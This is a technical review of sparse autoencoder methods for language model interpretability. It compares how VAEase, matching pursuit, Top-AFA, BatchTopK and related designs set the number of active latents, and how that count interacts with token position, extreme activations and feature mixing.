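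Real activations also vary a little in every direction, so their strict dimension is d and there is no reason for γ to approach zero. When γ stays above zero, it acts as a cutoff. In the linear VAE that Lu and colleagues solve exactly, a direction with variance v gets a weight of √(v − γ), and directions with variance below γ get a weight of zero.

### VAEase on artificial data

Lu and colleagues tested VAEase on two artificial datasets. One had three flat manifolds of dimension 4 in a 40-dimensional space, and the other had four curved manifolds, of dimensions 5, 5, 10 and 10, in a 100-dimensional space. All the methods reached an error of about 0.001 or less, using linear decoders for the flat data and nonlinear ones for the curved data.

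| Manifold | True dimension | Latents used by VAEase | By the VAE | By TopK | With an L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, first | 4 | 5 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| Flat, second | 4 | 4 | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Flat, third | 4 | 4 | 13 | 7 | 8 |
| Curved, first | 5 | 5 | 17 | 10 | 20 |
| Curved, second | 5 | 5 | 21 | 12 | 26 |
| Curved, third | 10 | 11 | 20 | 18 | 39 |
| Curved, fourth | 10 | 11 | 19 | 19 | 29 |

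VAEase's latent count was within one of the true dimension on every manifold. The VAE used 13 latents on the flat data, close to the sum of the three dimensions, 12, as expected when all inputs share a fixed set of latents.

These figures count the latents whose average over a whole manifold was high (or, for the variational models, whose noise was low), so they differ from average L0. TopK had k = 4 on the flat data, so it can't have had ten active latents at any one point and must have switched between different sets of four. The experiment is good evidence that VAEase can cover a region with a single support, which is harder than getting the number right at each point. It also shows that a linear decoder can work when the flat regions suit it.

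### Images and language model activations

The true dimension of real data is unknown, so the table compares the average number of active latents with the reconstruction error (in brackets).

| Data | L1 penalty | TopK | VAE | VAEase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.1 (10.4) | 16.0 (10.1) | 18.0 (9.81) | 16.2 (9.71) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 19.0 (8.69) | 15.0 (8.11) | 18.1 (8.42) | 12.4 (8.39) |
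| Pythia activations | 38.2 (46.2) | 30.0 (45.1) | 87.9 (48.0) | 22.5 (39.5) |
| Text embeddings | 61.9 (0.224) | 30.0 (0.217) | 90.0 (0.277) | 16.7 (0.187) |

Lu and colleagues trained an image generator with 16 random inputs to imitate MNIST, which gave them images of roughly known dimension. The images have at most 16 dimensions, and VAEase estimated 14.9. Two estimators based on diffusion models gave 106 and 170.

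The number of active latents hardly seems to vary on MNIST, even though the paper motivates adaptive sparsity with the idea that a handwritten 1 needs fewer latents than an 8. It reports that the supports of two images of different digits differed by only 0.49 latents on average. Their active counts can't differ by more than that on average, so nearly every digit must have used the same 16 or so latents. On FashionMNIST, the supports of images from different classes differed by 2.1 latents, which leaves more room for the count to vary.

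On Pythia activations, the model had 25% fewer active latents than TopK and 12% less error. The experiment used about 2.1 million activations with 512 entries each, and these models had linear decoders. However, they had only 300 latents, while interpretability SAEs usually have many times more latents than the activation has entries. Lu and colleagues didn't examine what the latents represent, and they say that explaining the language model was outside the scope of their work. The model also wasn't near the limit that the theorem describes, because an error of 39.5 over 512 entries is about 0.08 per entry, which is roughly where γ would settle.

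A VAEase latent is rarely exactly zero, so the number of active latents depends on a cutoff between large and small values, and many small values could together carry information, as in SoftSAE's early training. On FashionMNIST, removing the inactive latents one by one left the error almost unchanged. The paper reports similar results on its other datasets but doesn't show them.

### Sampling noise before a hard TopK

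Combining a variational encoder with TopK works badly. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs that add noise to every latent and then keep the largest 256 of 2,048. They used activations from a small one-layer language model and did 13 runs for most settings.

The noise mostly decided which latents were active. In an ordinary TopK SAE, the typical gap between the 256th and 257th scores was 0.0001, while the minimum standard deviation in their encoder was 0.05. At a moderate noise level, encoding the same token twice gave two sets of 256 latents that shared only about 50, compared with 32 for two random sets. About a quarter of the selected latents had a mean of zero, so noise alone made them active.

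This made reconstruction worse. The SAE explained 90% of the variance without sampling, 75% with the least noise and 25% with the most. Removing the information penalty recovered only 3.9% of the loss in one comparison, so the penalty was not the main cause. BatchTopK had the same problem. JumpReLU kept a steadier set of latents, but their number ranged from 122 to 331 for a target of 256. With little noise, the number stayed near 270, the same as without sampling.

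Baker and Li did not test VAEase, and these failures may not carry over to it. In VAEase, σᵢ determines whether a latent is on, and the encoder computes σᵢ deterministically from the activation, so the noise affects only the latents' values.

### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit is a method from the 1990s for finding sparse codes one latent at a time. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, turned it into an SAE encoder, MP-SAE, which their companion paper *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) tests on larger models. The remainder r starts as x − c, and each step does the following:

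1. Compute dᵢ·r for every dictionary direction, and pick the largest.
2. Add that number to the latent's value.
3. Subtract the number times the direction from r.

Suppose x − c is (3, 2, 1), and the dictionary contains the axis directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ as well as d₄ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Their first scores are 3, 2, 1 and 3.4, so the encoder selects d₄ first.

| Step | Latent picked | Value | Remainder | Squared error |
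|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | (3, 2, 1) | 14 |
| 1 | d₄ | 3.4 | (0.96, −0.72, 1) | 2.44 |
| 2 | d₃ | 1 | (0.96, −0.72, 0) | 1.44 |
| 3 | d₁ | 0.96 | (0, −0.72, 0) | 0.52 |

With a tolerance of 1 on the squared error, the encoder stops here with three active latents. For a token at c + 3d₄, it would stop after one.

The second step shows the advantage of matching pursuit over scoring all latents at once. In the original scores, d₁ and d₂ rank above d₃, but d₄ already covers most of what they would add. TopK with k = 3 would pick d₄, d₁ and d₂ and count the same part of the activation twice. If it used those scores as values, its squared error would be 12.6. Each matching pursuit step lowers the squared error by the square of the value it adds, so it can never raise the error.

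In the example, matching pursuit also misses two codes that would reproduce the point exactly, because it never revises the 3.4. One code uses the three axis directions. The other uses the three latents that matching pursuit picked, with values of 2.5 for d₄, 1.5 for d₁ and 1 for d₃. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) notes that, in general, finding the best code with a limited number of latents is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case, and that this greedy search is not guaranteed to find it.

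An older variant, orthogonal matching pursuit, refits all the chosen values after each step. If all the picked directions lie within a flat m-dimensional region through c, and latents can be negative, this variant reaches zero error in at most m steps. The lack of refitting may matter less in trained MP-SAEs than in the example, because *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that the remainder is often nearly perpendicular to every direction picked so far.

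### Tolerance or a fixed number of steps

The published models used a tolerance only on artificial data. *From Flat to Hierarchical* describes a dataset with 20 concepts, nine of which can appear only with a parent concept. The encoder stopped when the remainder was shorter than 0.05, or when further steps no longer changed the support. The encoder needs the second rule because some remainders can't shrink any further. In the worked example, no direction has a positive score after step 3, so more steps would leave the squared error at 0.52.

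Here the count did follow the input. When directions at the same level of the hierarchy had correlations of 0 or 0.3, MP-SAE recovered the concepts and activated the right latents with the right values. Unlike the other SAEs, it did not need the average number of concepts, 1.36, as a setting. Each concept varied in strength, so the number of concepts present equalled the local dimension, and MP-SAE's count matched both. But the data had no noise, and a typical concept was 30 times as strong as the tolerance.

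On real activations, every model took a fixed number of steps:

- 5 for models trained on images and captions together
- 10 for the main MNIST comparison
- 100 for a small language model trained on children's stories

The encoder in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) also runs for a fixed number of steps. It compares absolute scores, so it can give a latent a negative value. In the worked example, a fourth step would therefore remove the remaining −0.72. With a fixed number of steps, the count can fall below k only if the encoder picks the same latent twice or runs out of useful ones.

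In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, "adaptive sparsity" means that the number of steps can be changed after training, for all tokens at once. On the children's stories, the error of an MP-SAE trained with 100 steps kept falling when the encoder took more steps, while a TopK SAE became much worse beyond its training k. This makes it plausible to train with a fixed number of steps and afterwards stop encoding each token once its error falls below a tolerance. The paper suggests aiming for a chosen error in this way, but gives no counts for individual tokens.

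MP-SAE also reconstructed activations from four image models better than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. In the MNIST experiments of Costa and colleagues, the latents picked first tended to look like whole digits, and later ones added pen strokes. Stopping at a tolerance would then use more latents for digits that are unlike the standard shapes. The main drawback is the extra computation, because the encoder must compare the remainder with the dictionary at every step.

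### Matching lengths with Top-AFA

Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, choose the number of active latents from the length of the activation. If the dictionary directions are perpendicular unit vectors, the code has the same length as the activation, measured from c, by Pythagoras' theorem. Their method, Top-AFA, therefore ranks the latents by score and keeps the number that brings the code's length closest to the activation's. An extra loss term penalises any remaining difference.

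The paper's theory is weak for large dictionaries because its error bound depends on ε(h − 1), where h is the number of latents and ε is the largest absolute cosine between two directions. For 12,288 latents in 768 dimensions, ε(h − 1) is at least 430, so the bound only guarantees that the code's squared length is at least 1/431 of the activation's squared length.

Even in the ideal case, matching lengths doesn't produce a sparse code. If an activation has coefficients of 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, its length is 3.77, and the code reaches that length only when all four latents are active. The code would also have to include any small noise coefficients. The rule is also sensitive to scale. If every score were 20% too high, one latent would give a length of 3.6 and two would give 4.33, so Top-AFA would keep just one.

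In tests on layers 6, 7 and 8 of GPT-2, Top-AFA had between 2,037 and 2,104 active latents per token at the recommended setting. That is more than the activation's 768 dimensions, so the active directions are linearly dependent and the codes can't be unique. Lee and colleagues report that Top-AFA reconstructs better than TopK and BatchTopK on layers 6 and 8. But all three had errors of about 0.02% on those layers, and the other two used only 1,024 active latents.

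The method also replaces k with another setting, the weight of the length-matching loss. These are the results for layer 6:

| Weight | Average active latents | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 2,344 | 0.02% |
| 1/32 | 2,037 | 0.02% |
| 1/64 | 1,110 | 2.9% |
| 1/128 | 315 | 13.2% |

TopK had an error of 2.6% with 256 active latents and 6.5% with 32, so Top-AFA did much worse whenever its codes were at all sparse. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the weight needs tuning and that they don't know why 1/32 works best.

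### What takes the place of k

| Method | What sets the count | What someone still has to choose | Average count on language model activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAEase | A price per latent that falls with the error | Number of latents | 22.5 |
| Matching pursuit with a tolerance | The error left after each step | Tolerance | Not measured |
| Top-AFA | The length of the activation | Weight of the length-matching loss | 2,037–2,104 |

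SpaDE belongs with these methods in one respect, since its count depends on a learned scale and a penalty weight instead of a k.

A tolerance is most likely to follow the local dimension when variance is spread thinly. Suppose again that several regions have the same total variance, spread evenly over m perpendicular directions. An ideal encoder that stops once 10% of the variance is left needs about 0.44m latents when m is large, or around 55 for a region with 126 dimensions. A fixed penalty per latent could give that region only one or two. On real data, VAEase would probably behave more like the fixed penalty, because γ is the same for every token.

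But a tolerance doesn't minimize total error for a given average number of latents. It keeps adding latents to a token with thinly spread variance even when each would reduce the error more on another token. The tolerance also has to be larger than the noise, or the count would depend mostly on how noisy a token is. An extra latent removes only about 2% of random noise spread over 768 dimensions, so halving the noise would take more than 30 latents that represent only noise.

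## How active-latent counts vary with token position and context

An SAE that can vary its number of active latents may do so for reasons largely unrelated to local dimension. Researchers have published wide distributions of this number, but BOS is the only group of tokens they identify in them. Most of the evidence on position and context therefore comes from two indirect measures, the dimension of the activations and the SAE's error. A few extreme activations can distort both measures.

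### Distributions of the count

Bussmann and colleagues plotted the number of active latents per token for a BatchTopK SAE, which ranged from one to more than 80. Chance alone would produce some of this spread. Suppose every ordinary token varied in 64 independent directions and each coefficient had an even chance of passing the threshold. The average count would be 32, with a standard deviation of 4, so nearly all tokens would have between 20 and 44 active latents and none could have more than 64. If the SAE in the plot had an average of 32, the paper's most common setting, ordinary tokens must differ in how many directions matter or in how large their coefficients are, but we can't tell which from the distribution.

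BOS also forms a separate lower peak in the Mutual Choice distribution in an appendix by Ayonrinde, but at about 10 latents instead of the one in that plot. Ayonrinde points out that an ideal SAE would need only one latent for BOS.

Training creates little pressure to remove the extra nine latents, because spreading them across the other 63 tokens of a sequence would add an average of only one-seventh of a latent per token.

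Neither paper divides the ordinary tokens by position, type or text. *Gemma Scope* breaks down error and damage to predictions by position and by source of text, but gives sparsity only as an average. Yao and Du's test of AdaptiveK comes closest to a count by position, but its probe sets k without regard to how many latents a token needs. Running a published BatchTopK or JumpReLU SAE on ordinary text and averaging its active-latent counts by position and kind of token could fill this gap.

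### Dimension along a text

Lubana and colleagues measured how the spread of activations changes with position in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took the activation at the same position in many texts, scaled each one to length one, and compared every pair:

dimension at position t = 1 / (average squared cosine between pairs of texts)

If the activations spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, the average squared cosine is 1/k, so the formula gives k. In both models, the formula's value rose steadily along the sequence.

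As a control, they shuffled the positions within each text and repeated the calculation. This time the result stayed nearly flat, as it had to, because shuffling gives every position the same mixture of early and late tokens. The control shows that the estimator doesn't drift by itself, but it adds no evidence about the activations.

The formula estimates effective rank, which describes all the texts at once and so can differ greatly from local dimension. A hundred perpendicular lines through the origin have an effective rank of 100, but the local dimension is 1 everywhere except where they cross. Effective rank can therefore rise because later tokens come from more varied contexts, even if local dimension does not rise.

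The effective rank also depends on what the texts have in common, since the formula doesn't subtract the average activation. Suppose that half of every activation's squared length lies along one shared direction, and the rest spreads evenly over 1,000 others. The effective rank is then about 4. If the shared direction's portion falls to a fifth of the squared length, the effective rank rises to about 25, although the number of directions is the same.

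Another reason to expect local dimension to grow over the first few tokens is that the number of possible inputs grows. The activation at the first token after BOS depends only on BOS and that token, so it can take at most one value for each vocabulary entry. These values are isolated points, with a local dimension of zero. The next activation depends on two tokens after BOS and the one after that on three, so the possible points soon become so numerous that they look like a continuous cloud at any practical radius. Neither this argument nor effective rank establishes how long the growth continues.

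Lubana and colleagues also measured how much of an activation repeats earlier ones by projecting it onto the space spanned by the activations of the tokens before it. The activations of 500 earlier tokens explained up to 80% of its variance. Some of this doesn't depend on the particular text. In Gemma 2 2B, activations have 2,304 entries, so even 500 random directions would explain about 22% of the variance. Activations from an unrelated text would explain more, because all text shares some directions of high variance. The paper plots a baseline but doesn't describe how it was calculated, so it is hard to tell how much of the 80% depends on context.

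Consecutive activations overlap a good deal. A standard SAE encodes each token separately, so it must reactivate the latents for a passage's topic on every token. These latents can make up much of the active count without adding to the local dimension.

### Do SAEs assume a constant count?

Lubana and colleagues argue that SAEs make a wrong assumption about language. They treat training as a search for the most probable code. The reconstruction error reflects how likely the activation is given the code, and the sparsity penalty or constraint acts as a prior, which is how likely the code is before considering the activation. The loss is a sum over tokens, so the prior is a product of identical terms, one for each token. The number of active latents therefore has the same prior distribution at position 5 as at position 500. If later activations need more latents, that prior is wrong, and an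 SAE that allows too few active latents has to switch between different sets of them for nearby activations.

This criticism applies fully to TopK, because its prior allows only one count. BatchTopK and JumpReLU instead apply the same penalty per active latent to every token, and the count still depends on the activation. Suppose activations vary along 20 perpendicular directions at position 10 and 40 at position 1,000, with a Gaussian distribution of variance 1 along each. With a penalty of 0.25 per active latent, the threshold is 0.5, and about 62% of the coefficients exceed it in magnitude. The average count is then 12.3 at position 10 and 24.7 at position 1,000, although the prior is the same at both.

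A prior that took position into account would change these counts very little. Suppose that each of 12,288 latents is present independently with probability p, and that the activation contains Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each direction. If we ignore the prior on the latents' sizes, the price that gives the most probable code is

λ = 2σ² ln((1 − p)/p)

Doubling the expected number of latents from 24 to 48 lowers the error reduction required to activate a latent by about 11%, and the threshold by about 6%. If the aim is only to minimise squared error for a given average count, the required error reduction should be the same at every position, because lowering it at later positions would move latents to places where they remove less error.

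Whether BatchTopK's count rises with dimension along a text depends on whether the additional directions add to the total variance or spread the same variance more thinly. Lubana and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs and compared them with other designs on error and on how well the codes reflect events in a text, but they did not check whether the count rose with position.

### Error by position

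*Gemma Scope* reports the error at each position for JumpReLU SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. The error is close to zero at the start of a text and rises quickly over the first few tokens. After that, it depends on which part of the layer the SAE reconstructs:

- For attention outputs, the error keeps rising but is almost flat after about 100 tokens.
- For the outputs of the MLP, the part of the layer that handles each position separately, it peaks around the tenth token and then falls slightly.
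- For the residual stream, which is the activation itself, it keeps rising and levels off more slowly.

The paper's tentative explanation is that attention is most useful when it can draw on a lot of earlier text, while MLPs mostly process local patterns such as short phrases. Other layers, models and dictionary sizes gave similar curves. The BOS token can't explain the low error at the start, because the evaluation excluded special tokens.

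This pattern fits a dimension that grows with position, but it doesn't show that the active count failed to grow in proportion. In the example with 20 and 40 directions, the coefficients below the threshold leave an error of about 0.6 at position 10 and 1.2 at position 1,000, even though the count also doubles. As a share of the variance, the error is 3.1% at both positions. The *Gemma Scope* curves plot the error without dividing it by the variance, so some of the rise could reflect greater variance at later positions.

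The effect on the model's predictions is less clear. The measurements by position were noisy, though the SAEs seemed to do slightly less damage at the first few tokens. By source of text, they did the least damage on mathematics problems and the most on Europarl, a collection of parliamentary proceedings in many languages. The paper suggests this is because the mathematics is unusually formulaic and the SAEs were trained mostly on English text. If so, the damage on Europarl comes more from gaps in the dictionary than from a shortage of active latents.

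### Tokens that are hard for every SAE

Some tokens remain hard to reconstruct however large the dictionary is. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) compared Gemma Scope SAEs with between 16,000 and a million latents, of which about 60 were active per token on average. They predicted each token's squared error under a larger SAE by multiplying its error under a smaller one by a constant that was the same for every token. The predictions were accurate, although less so when the two SAEs differed greatly in size. Early positions can't explain this pattern, because the researchers used only tokens after position 200.

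A linear function of the activation also predicts the size of the error well, explaining between 70% and 95% of the variance in squared error between tokens for most SAEs outside the first and last few layers. Token identity alone predicts it much less well, so the size of the error depends on context too.

These results would make sense if hard tokens varied in more directions than easy ones. But Engels and colleagues don't report how many latents were active on each token, and a fixed threshold may already give hard tokens more active latents. Longer activations could also have larger errors without varying in more directions. It would help distinguish these explanations to divide each error by the activation's squared length and compare the result with the number of active latents.

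For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the fitted curve for unexplained variance falls from about 31% with 16,000 latents to 22% with a million, and levels off at 18.6%. Engels and colleagues added the best linear prediction of the error to the reconstruction. In the middle layers they examined most closely, the remaining error was nearly constant across dictionary sizes, at about 12% for layer 20, but fell when more latents were active. This pattern would be expected if the average number of active latents were too low for many tokens, but random noise would produce a similar one, since extra latents can fit a little of it.

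### A few extreme activations

Massive activations are extreme values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few token positions, often the first in a text. They are so large that they dominate any average over tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these values put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along a single direction in the middle layers of the ten models they studied.

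If w is the share of the variance along that direction, then

total error = w × (error along the direction) + (1 − w) × (error elsewhere)

where each error is a share of the variance in the part concerned. In GPT-2, w is about 0.97. An SAE that reproduces the main direction almost perfectly but misses 14% of everything else has a total error of only 0.4%. The most extreme case was Qwen-2.5-7B, where SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance elsewhere.

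Delisle and Tan checked how much this affects published SAEs by dividing the error elsewhere by the total error. A ratio near 1 means the total is a fair summary.

| SAEs | Median ratio |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | 1.02–1.05 |
| Pythia SAEs | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen Scope | 98.8 |
| Qwen Scope, without extreme activations | about 1.03 |

The distortion is therefore small for the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs that Engels and colleagues used. Few tokens cause it. At the early and middle layers tested, removing the extreme activations meant discarding only about 0.8% of the total (last row). Normalisation also affects the ratio. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the ratio was 10.9 when Delisle and Tan measured error on the original activations and 1.03 after they scaled each token as in training.

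Leaving out the first token position cut the main direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%.

Massive activations also show how badly a fixed count can fit a token. One latent along the main direction could reproduce nearly all of such an activation. Yet in TopK SAEs with k = 64 on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least slightly aligned with that direction (a cosine of 0.1 or more). Only about 1% of the latents in use were moderately aligned, so this can't be a coincidence. The active latents' components in other directions partly cancel out, and TopK has no penalty that favours one well-aligned latent over such a combination.

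Different training runs produce different combinations of latents. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 latents that mattered most to the model's predictions had no close match in a second run. After Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to the TopK loss, 95% of the top 50 had a match, while the average active count barely changed, from 64.0 to 63.5. The instability therefore came from the lack of a penalty on the latents' sizes, rather than from k alone.

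Delisle and Tan then removed the main direction before encoding and added it back to the reconstruction. This reduced the error outside that direction by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1% to 5% in the other models. They attribute the gain to freed capacity, but in GPT-2 about 84% of it came from ordinary tokens, and a TopK SAE can't use slots freed on one token to encode another. Most of the gain probably arose because the dictionary and encoder no longer had to handle the extreme tokens. Consistent with this, reducing k to 63 to offset the separately stored direction kept at least two thirds of the gain in the four models tested.

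### Separating context from new information

If much of an activation repeats earlier ones, an SAE could handle the repeated part separately and save its active latents for the rest. Lubana and colleagues propose a design of this kind, which they call Temporal Feature Analysis. For each token, it does the following:

1. Compute a preliminary code for the current activation and for each earlier one.
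2. Use attention to compare the current code with the earlier ones, and take a weighted average of those. This is the predictable code.
3. Subtract the predictable code's reconstruction from the current activation.
4. Encode the remainder with TopK or BatchTopK. This is the novel code.
5. Add the two reconstructions together.

Only the novel code has to be sparse. The predictable code isn't a pure forecast, because the current activation helps choose the weights in step 2.

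They trained this design and three standard SAEs on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B. The table shows the reconstruction error, with the variance explained in brackets. "Prediction only" is a version trained without the novel code.

| Text | ReLU | TopK | BatchTopK | Prediction only | Temporal Feature Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.20 (60%) | 0.155 (71%) | 0.152 (72%) | 0.34 (29%) | 0.139 (73%) |
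| Web text | 0.19 (69%) | 0.144 (78%) | 0.139 (79%) | 0.36 (40%) | 0.139 (79%) |
| Code | 0.20 (65%) | 0.154 (75%) | 0.149 (75%) | 0.38 (33%) | 0.152 (75%) |

Temporal Feature Analysis did slightly better than BatchTopK on stories, the same on web text and slightly worse on source code. That is a small improvement if the predictable code really represents most of what the sparse novel code would otherwise have to. However, the design was a first attempt with little tuning, and the two codes compete during training. On a deeper layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the novel code often ended up representing most of the activation.

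The predictable part supplied between 74% and 81% of the reconstruction's length but explained only 11% to 17% of the variance on its own, compared with about 65% for the novel part. Length and variance measure different things, since a component that hardly changes between tokens can be long and explain almost no variance. Lubana and colleagues nevertheless compare the predictable part's share of the length with the 80% of variance that earlier tokens explained. The equations for Temporal Feature Analysis don't include the constant vector c of an ordinary SAE, so the predictable part may have to represent the average activation as well as the context.

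The predictable code seems to capture something about context. Its similarity to the slowly changing part of the activations was about 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for the standard SAEs' codes. In stories, tokens from the same event had similar predictable codes, while the standard SAEs mostly grouped tokens by word.

The active count does not have its usual meaning in this design, because the small k covers only the novel part. About 2,000 latents take part in the predictable code, and the average number active on a token is roughly 100 times the code's effective rank of 20 to 30. This may be acceptable if people interpret the predictable code through similarities between tokens, but they couldn't read it as a short list of concepts.

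Temporal Feature Analysis also leaves open whether the number of active latents needed for the remainder varies with position. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that their prior on the novel code is the same at every position. If the remainder's dimension stayed constant along a text, a fixed k would suit the remainder better than it suits the whole activation. They could check whether it does by applying their dimension formula to the remainders, but they report the results only for the original activations.

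### A lookup table for each token

A simpler design removes the part of the activation that depends only on the current token. The research post *Tokenized SAEs* bases this design on the observation that a token's activation in the middle of a text is often close to its activation right after BOS, with no other context. Common tokens also appear so often in training that ordinary SAEs use many latents to reproduce them.

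The design adds a table with one learned vector t for each entry in the vocabulary:

x̂ = c + t(token) + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_N d_N

The encoder works as before, and the table affects only the reconstruction. Each vector in the table starts at about half of its token's activation right after BOS, then changes during training.

The table improved reconstruction at every layer tested in GPT-2 Small. TopK SAEs with a table generally reached the same level of damage to predictions about eight times faster. For Pythia-1.4B, the post compares SAEs with k = 50 after training on 70 million tokens. The middle columns show the increase in the model's prediction loss.

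| Layer | TopK | TopK with a table | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.076 | 0.045 | 41% |
| 16 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 32% |
| 20 | 0.155 | 0.121 | 22% |

The relative benefit shrinks at later layers, as expected if activations there depend less on the current token. These SAEs had little training, so part of the gain may come from faster learning, although the post reports no sign of the ordinary SAEs catching up.

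When a region belongs to a single token, the table can replace the extra latent in the "m + 1" rule, which moves the reconstruction from c to the region. Subtracting the same vector from every occurrence of a token doesn't change how those activations vary, so the local dimension around them stays the same. The number of latents needed should therefore fall closer to m, although latents for a constant topic or language would still add to it.

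Comparing at equal k is also fairer here than for Temporal Feature Analysis, because the table adds only one vector per token. However, the table adds memory, tripling the total size of the GPT-2 SAEs. In the SAEs for layers 5 to 10, between 10% and 50% of the latents never activated. In general, SAEs with a table had up to twice as many of these dead latents as ordinary TopK SAEs.

The main tests used the same k for every token, which wastes some of the table's advantage. The table could reproduce the BOS activation with no active latents, and the token after BOS would need very few. Combining the table with BatchTopK would let the SAE use more active latents on tokens whose activations depend more on context.

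## How the chosen count changes the features that are learned

The number of active latents affects which directions an SAE learns, as well as how closely it reconstructs each activation. If the number is too small, latents blend concepts that occur together, which lowers the reconstruction error. The clearest evidence comes from artificial data, where researchers know the correct directions. Most of this evidence concerns the average count, and much less of it covers cases where the average is right but the counts on individual tokens are wrong.

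### Mixing in artificial data

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built activations from five perpendicular directions, which they call features. Each feature was present 40% of the time, so an activation contained two on average. One of them, feature 0, had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of 2 active latents learned all five directions. When they started an SAE at this correct solution and trained it with an average of 1.8 active latents, the latents for the other four features each picked up some of feature 0's direction.

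With negative correlations, the latents picked up a negative amount of feature 0, and with no correlation they didn't mix features at all. Negative mixing could be common in language models, because most pairs of topics rarely appear together. The paper's example is a latent for French poetry that contains a little negative "Harry Potter". Steering a model by adding that latent's direction would also subtract some "Harry Potter", and a negative amount of that feature may not correspond to anything the model ever represents.

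A larger experiment used 50 features, with an average of 11 present. An SAE with an average L0 of 11 recovered them all. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for common features were the worst. At 18, some latents mixed features but many were correct, so setting L0 too high did less harm than setting it too low.

Reconstruction error does not show when L0 is too low. With 5 active latents, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true directions. Someone choosing between them by error at equal sparsity, as most SAE papers do, would reject the correct dictionary.

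The damage from too low an L0 is also hard to undo. When L0 started at 2 and moved gradually to 11 during training, many of the SAE's latents were still wrong at the end, whereas an SAE that started at 20 and moved to 11 learned the right features.

### Two features and one active latent

An example with two features shows why mixing them helps. Suppose f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature has strength 1 when present. The SAE has two latents but can activate only one per token, and c is zero. The table compares latents that point along f₁ and f₂ with a version in which the first latent points along 0.85f₁ + 0.53f₂.

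| Features present | Share of tokens | Squared error, separate latents | Squared error, first latent mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ only | 30% | 0 | 0.28 |
| f₂ only | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 30% | 1 | 0.11 |
| Neither | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.11 |

The mixed latent increases the error when f₁ is alone, but reduces it by much more when both features are present. No other pair of directions has a lower average error in this example, so a perfectly trained SAE would learn the mixture.

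Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for TopK SAEs. Take the correct dictionary and tilt latent i slightly towards feature j, by an amount ε. The average error then changes at the rate

−2 P(A) × (average of mᵢmⱼ on A)

where A is the set of tokens on which latent i is active and feature j is present but left out, and mᵢ and mⱼ are the strengths of the two features. The rate is negative whenever such tokens exist, so gradient descent moves away from the correct dictionary even if training starts there.

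The proof doesn't explain the sign of the mixing, although the paper suggests that it does. Feature strengths are positive, so the formula always favours positive mixing. In the table, the best mixture is positive even though the two features are negatively correlated. They occur together on 30% of tokens, compared with the 36% expected if they were independent.

This is probably because the SAE in the proof has no constant vector c, while the trained ones do. The vector c can supply the average amount of whatever the active latents leave out. Including feature j in a latent then improves the reconstruction only if the missing amount of j is above average when the latent is active, and subtracting j improves it if the missing amount is below average. The sign would then follow the correlation, as it does in the experiments.

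### Looking for the right average

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the dictionary. If several latents contain the same feature, their directions become more alike. Two latents that each contain 0.3 of a shared feature have a cosine of at least 0.09 in the simplest case, where everything else is perpendicular. Their measure, c_dec, is the average absolute cosine over all pairs of dictionary directions. In the 50-feature data, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

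They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. c_dec rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Across more than 100 tasks, probes that detected concepts from a few latents did best at an L0 near 200. Most of the public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100, which they consider too low.

The evidence supports a lower limit on the count better than it supports a particular value. On layer 5 of Gemma, c_dec is almost flat over a wide range above 200, and its minimum lies somewhere in that range. On layer 12, the minimum is near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values, and suggest using it alongside other tests.

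A low c_dec also doesn't show that the features are right. Any set of perpendicular directions scores zero, whether or not the directions mean anything, and random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space would score only about 0.017. The measure is useful for comparing SAEs that differ only in L0, but the result for language models is persuasive because c_dec agrees with probing.

The right average also depends on the size of the dictionary. When the researchers trained an SAE with only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 was about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features were present on average. The value of 200 therefore applies to dictionaries of roughly the size they trained, and a much smaller dictionary should use fewer latents per token.

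### When the average is right but the tokens are wrong

The condition in the proof concerns individual tokens, so a TopK SAE can satisfy it even when k equals the average number of features. Suppose that half of all tokens contain three features, half contain seven, and k is 5. The SAE leaves out two features on every seven-feature token, which pushes the latents towards mixing features. The spare latents on three-feature tokens don't fully counteract this push. When no feature is missing, tilting a latent by ε adds only a multiple of ε² to the error, which is negligible when ε is small.

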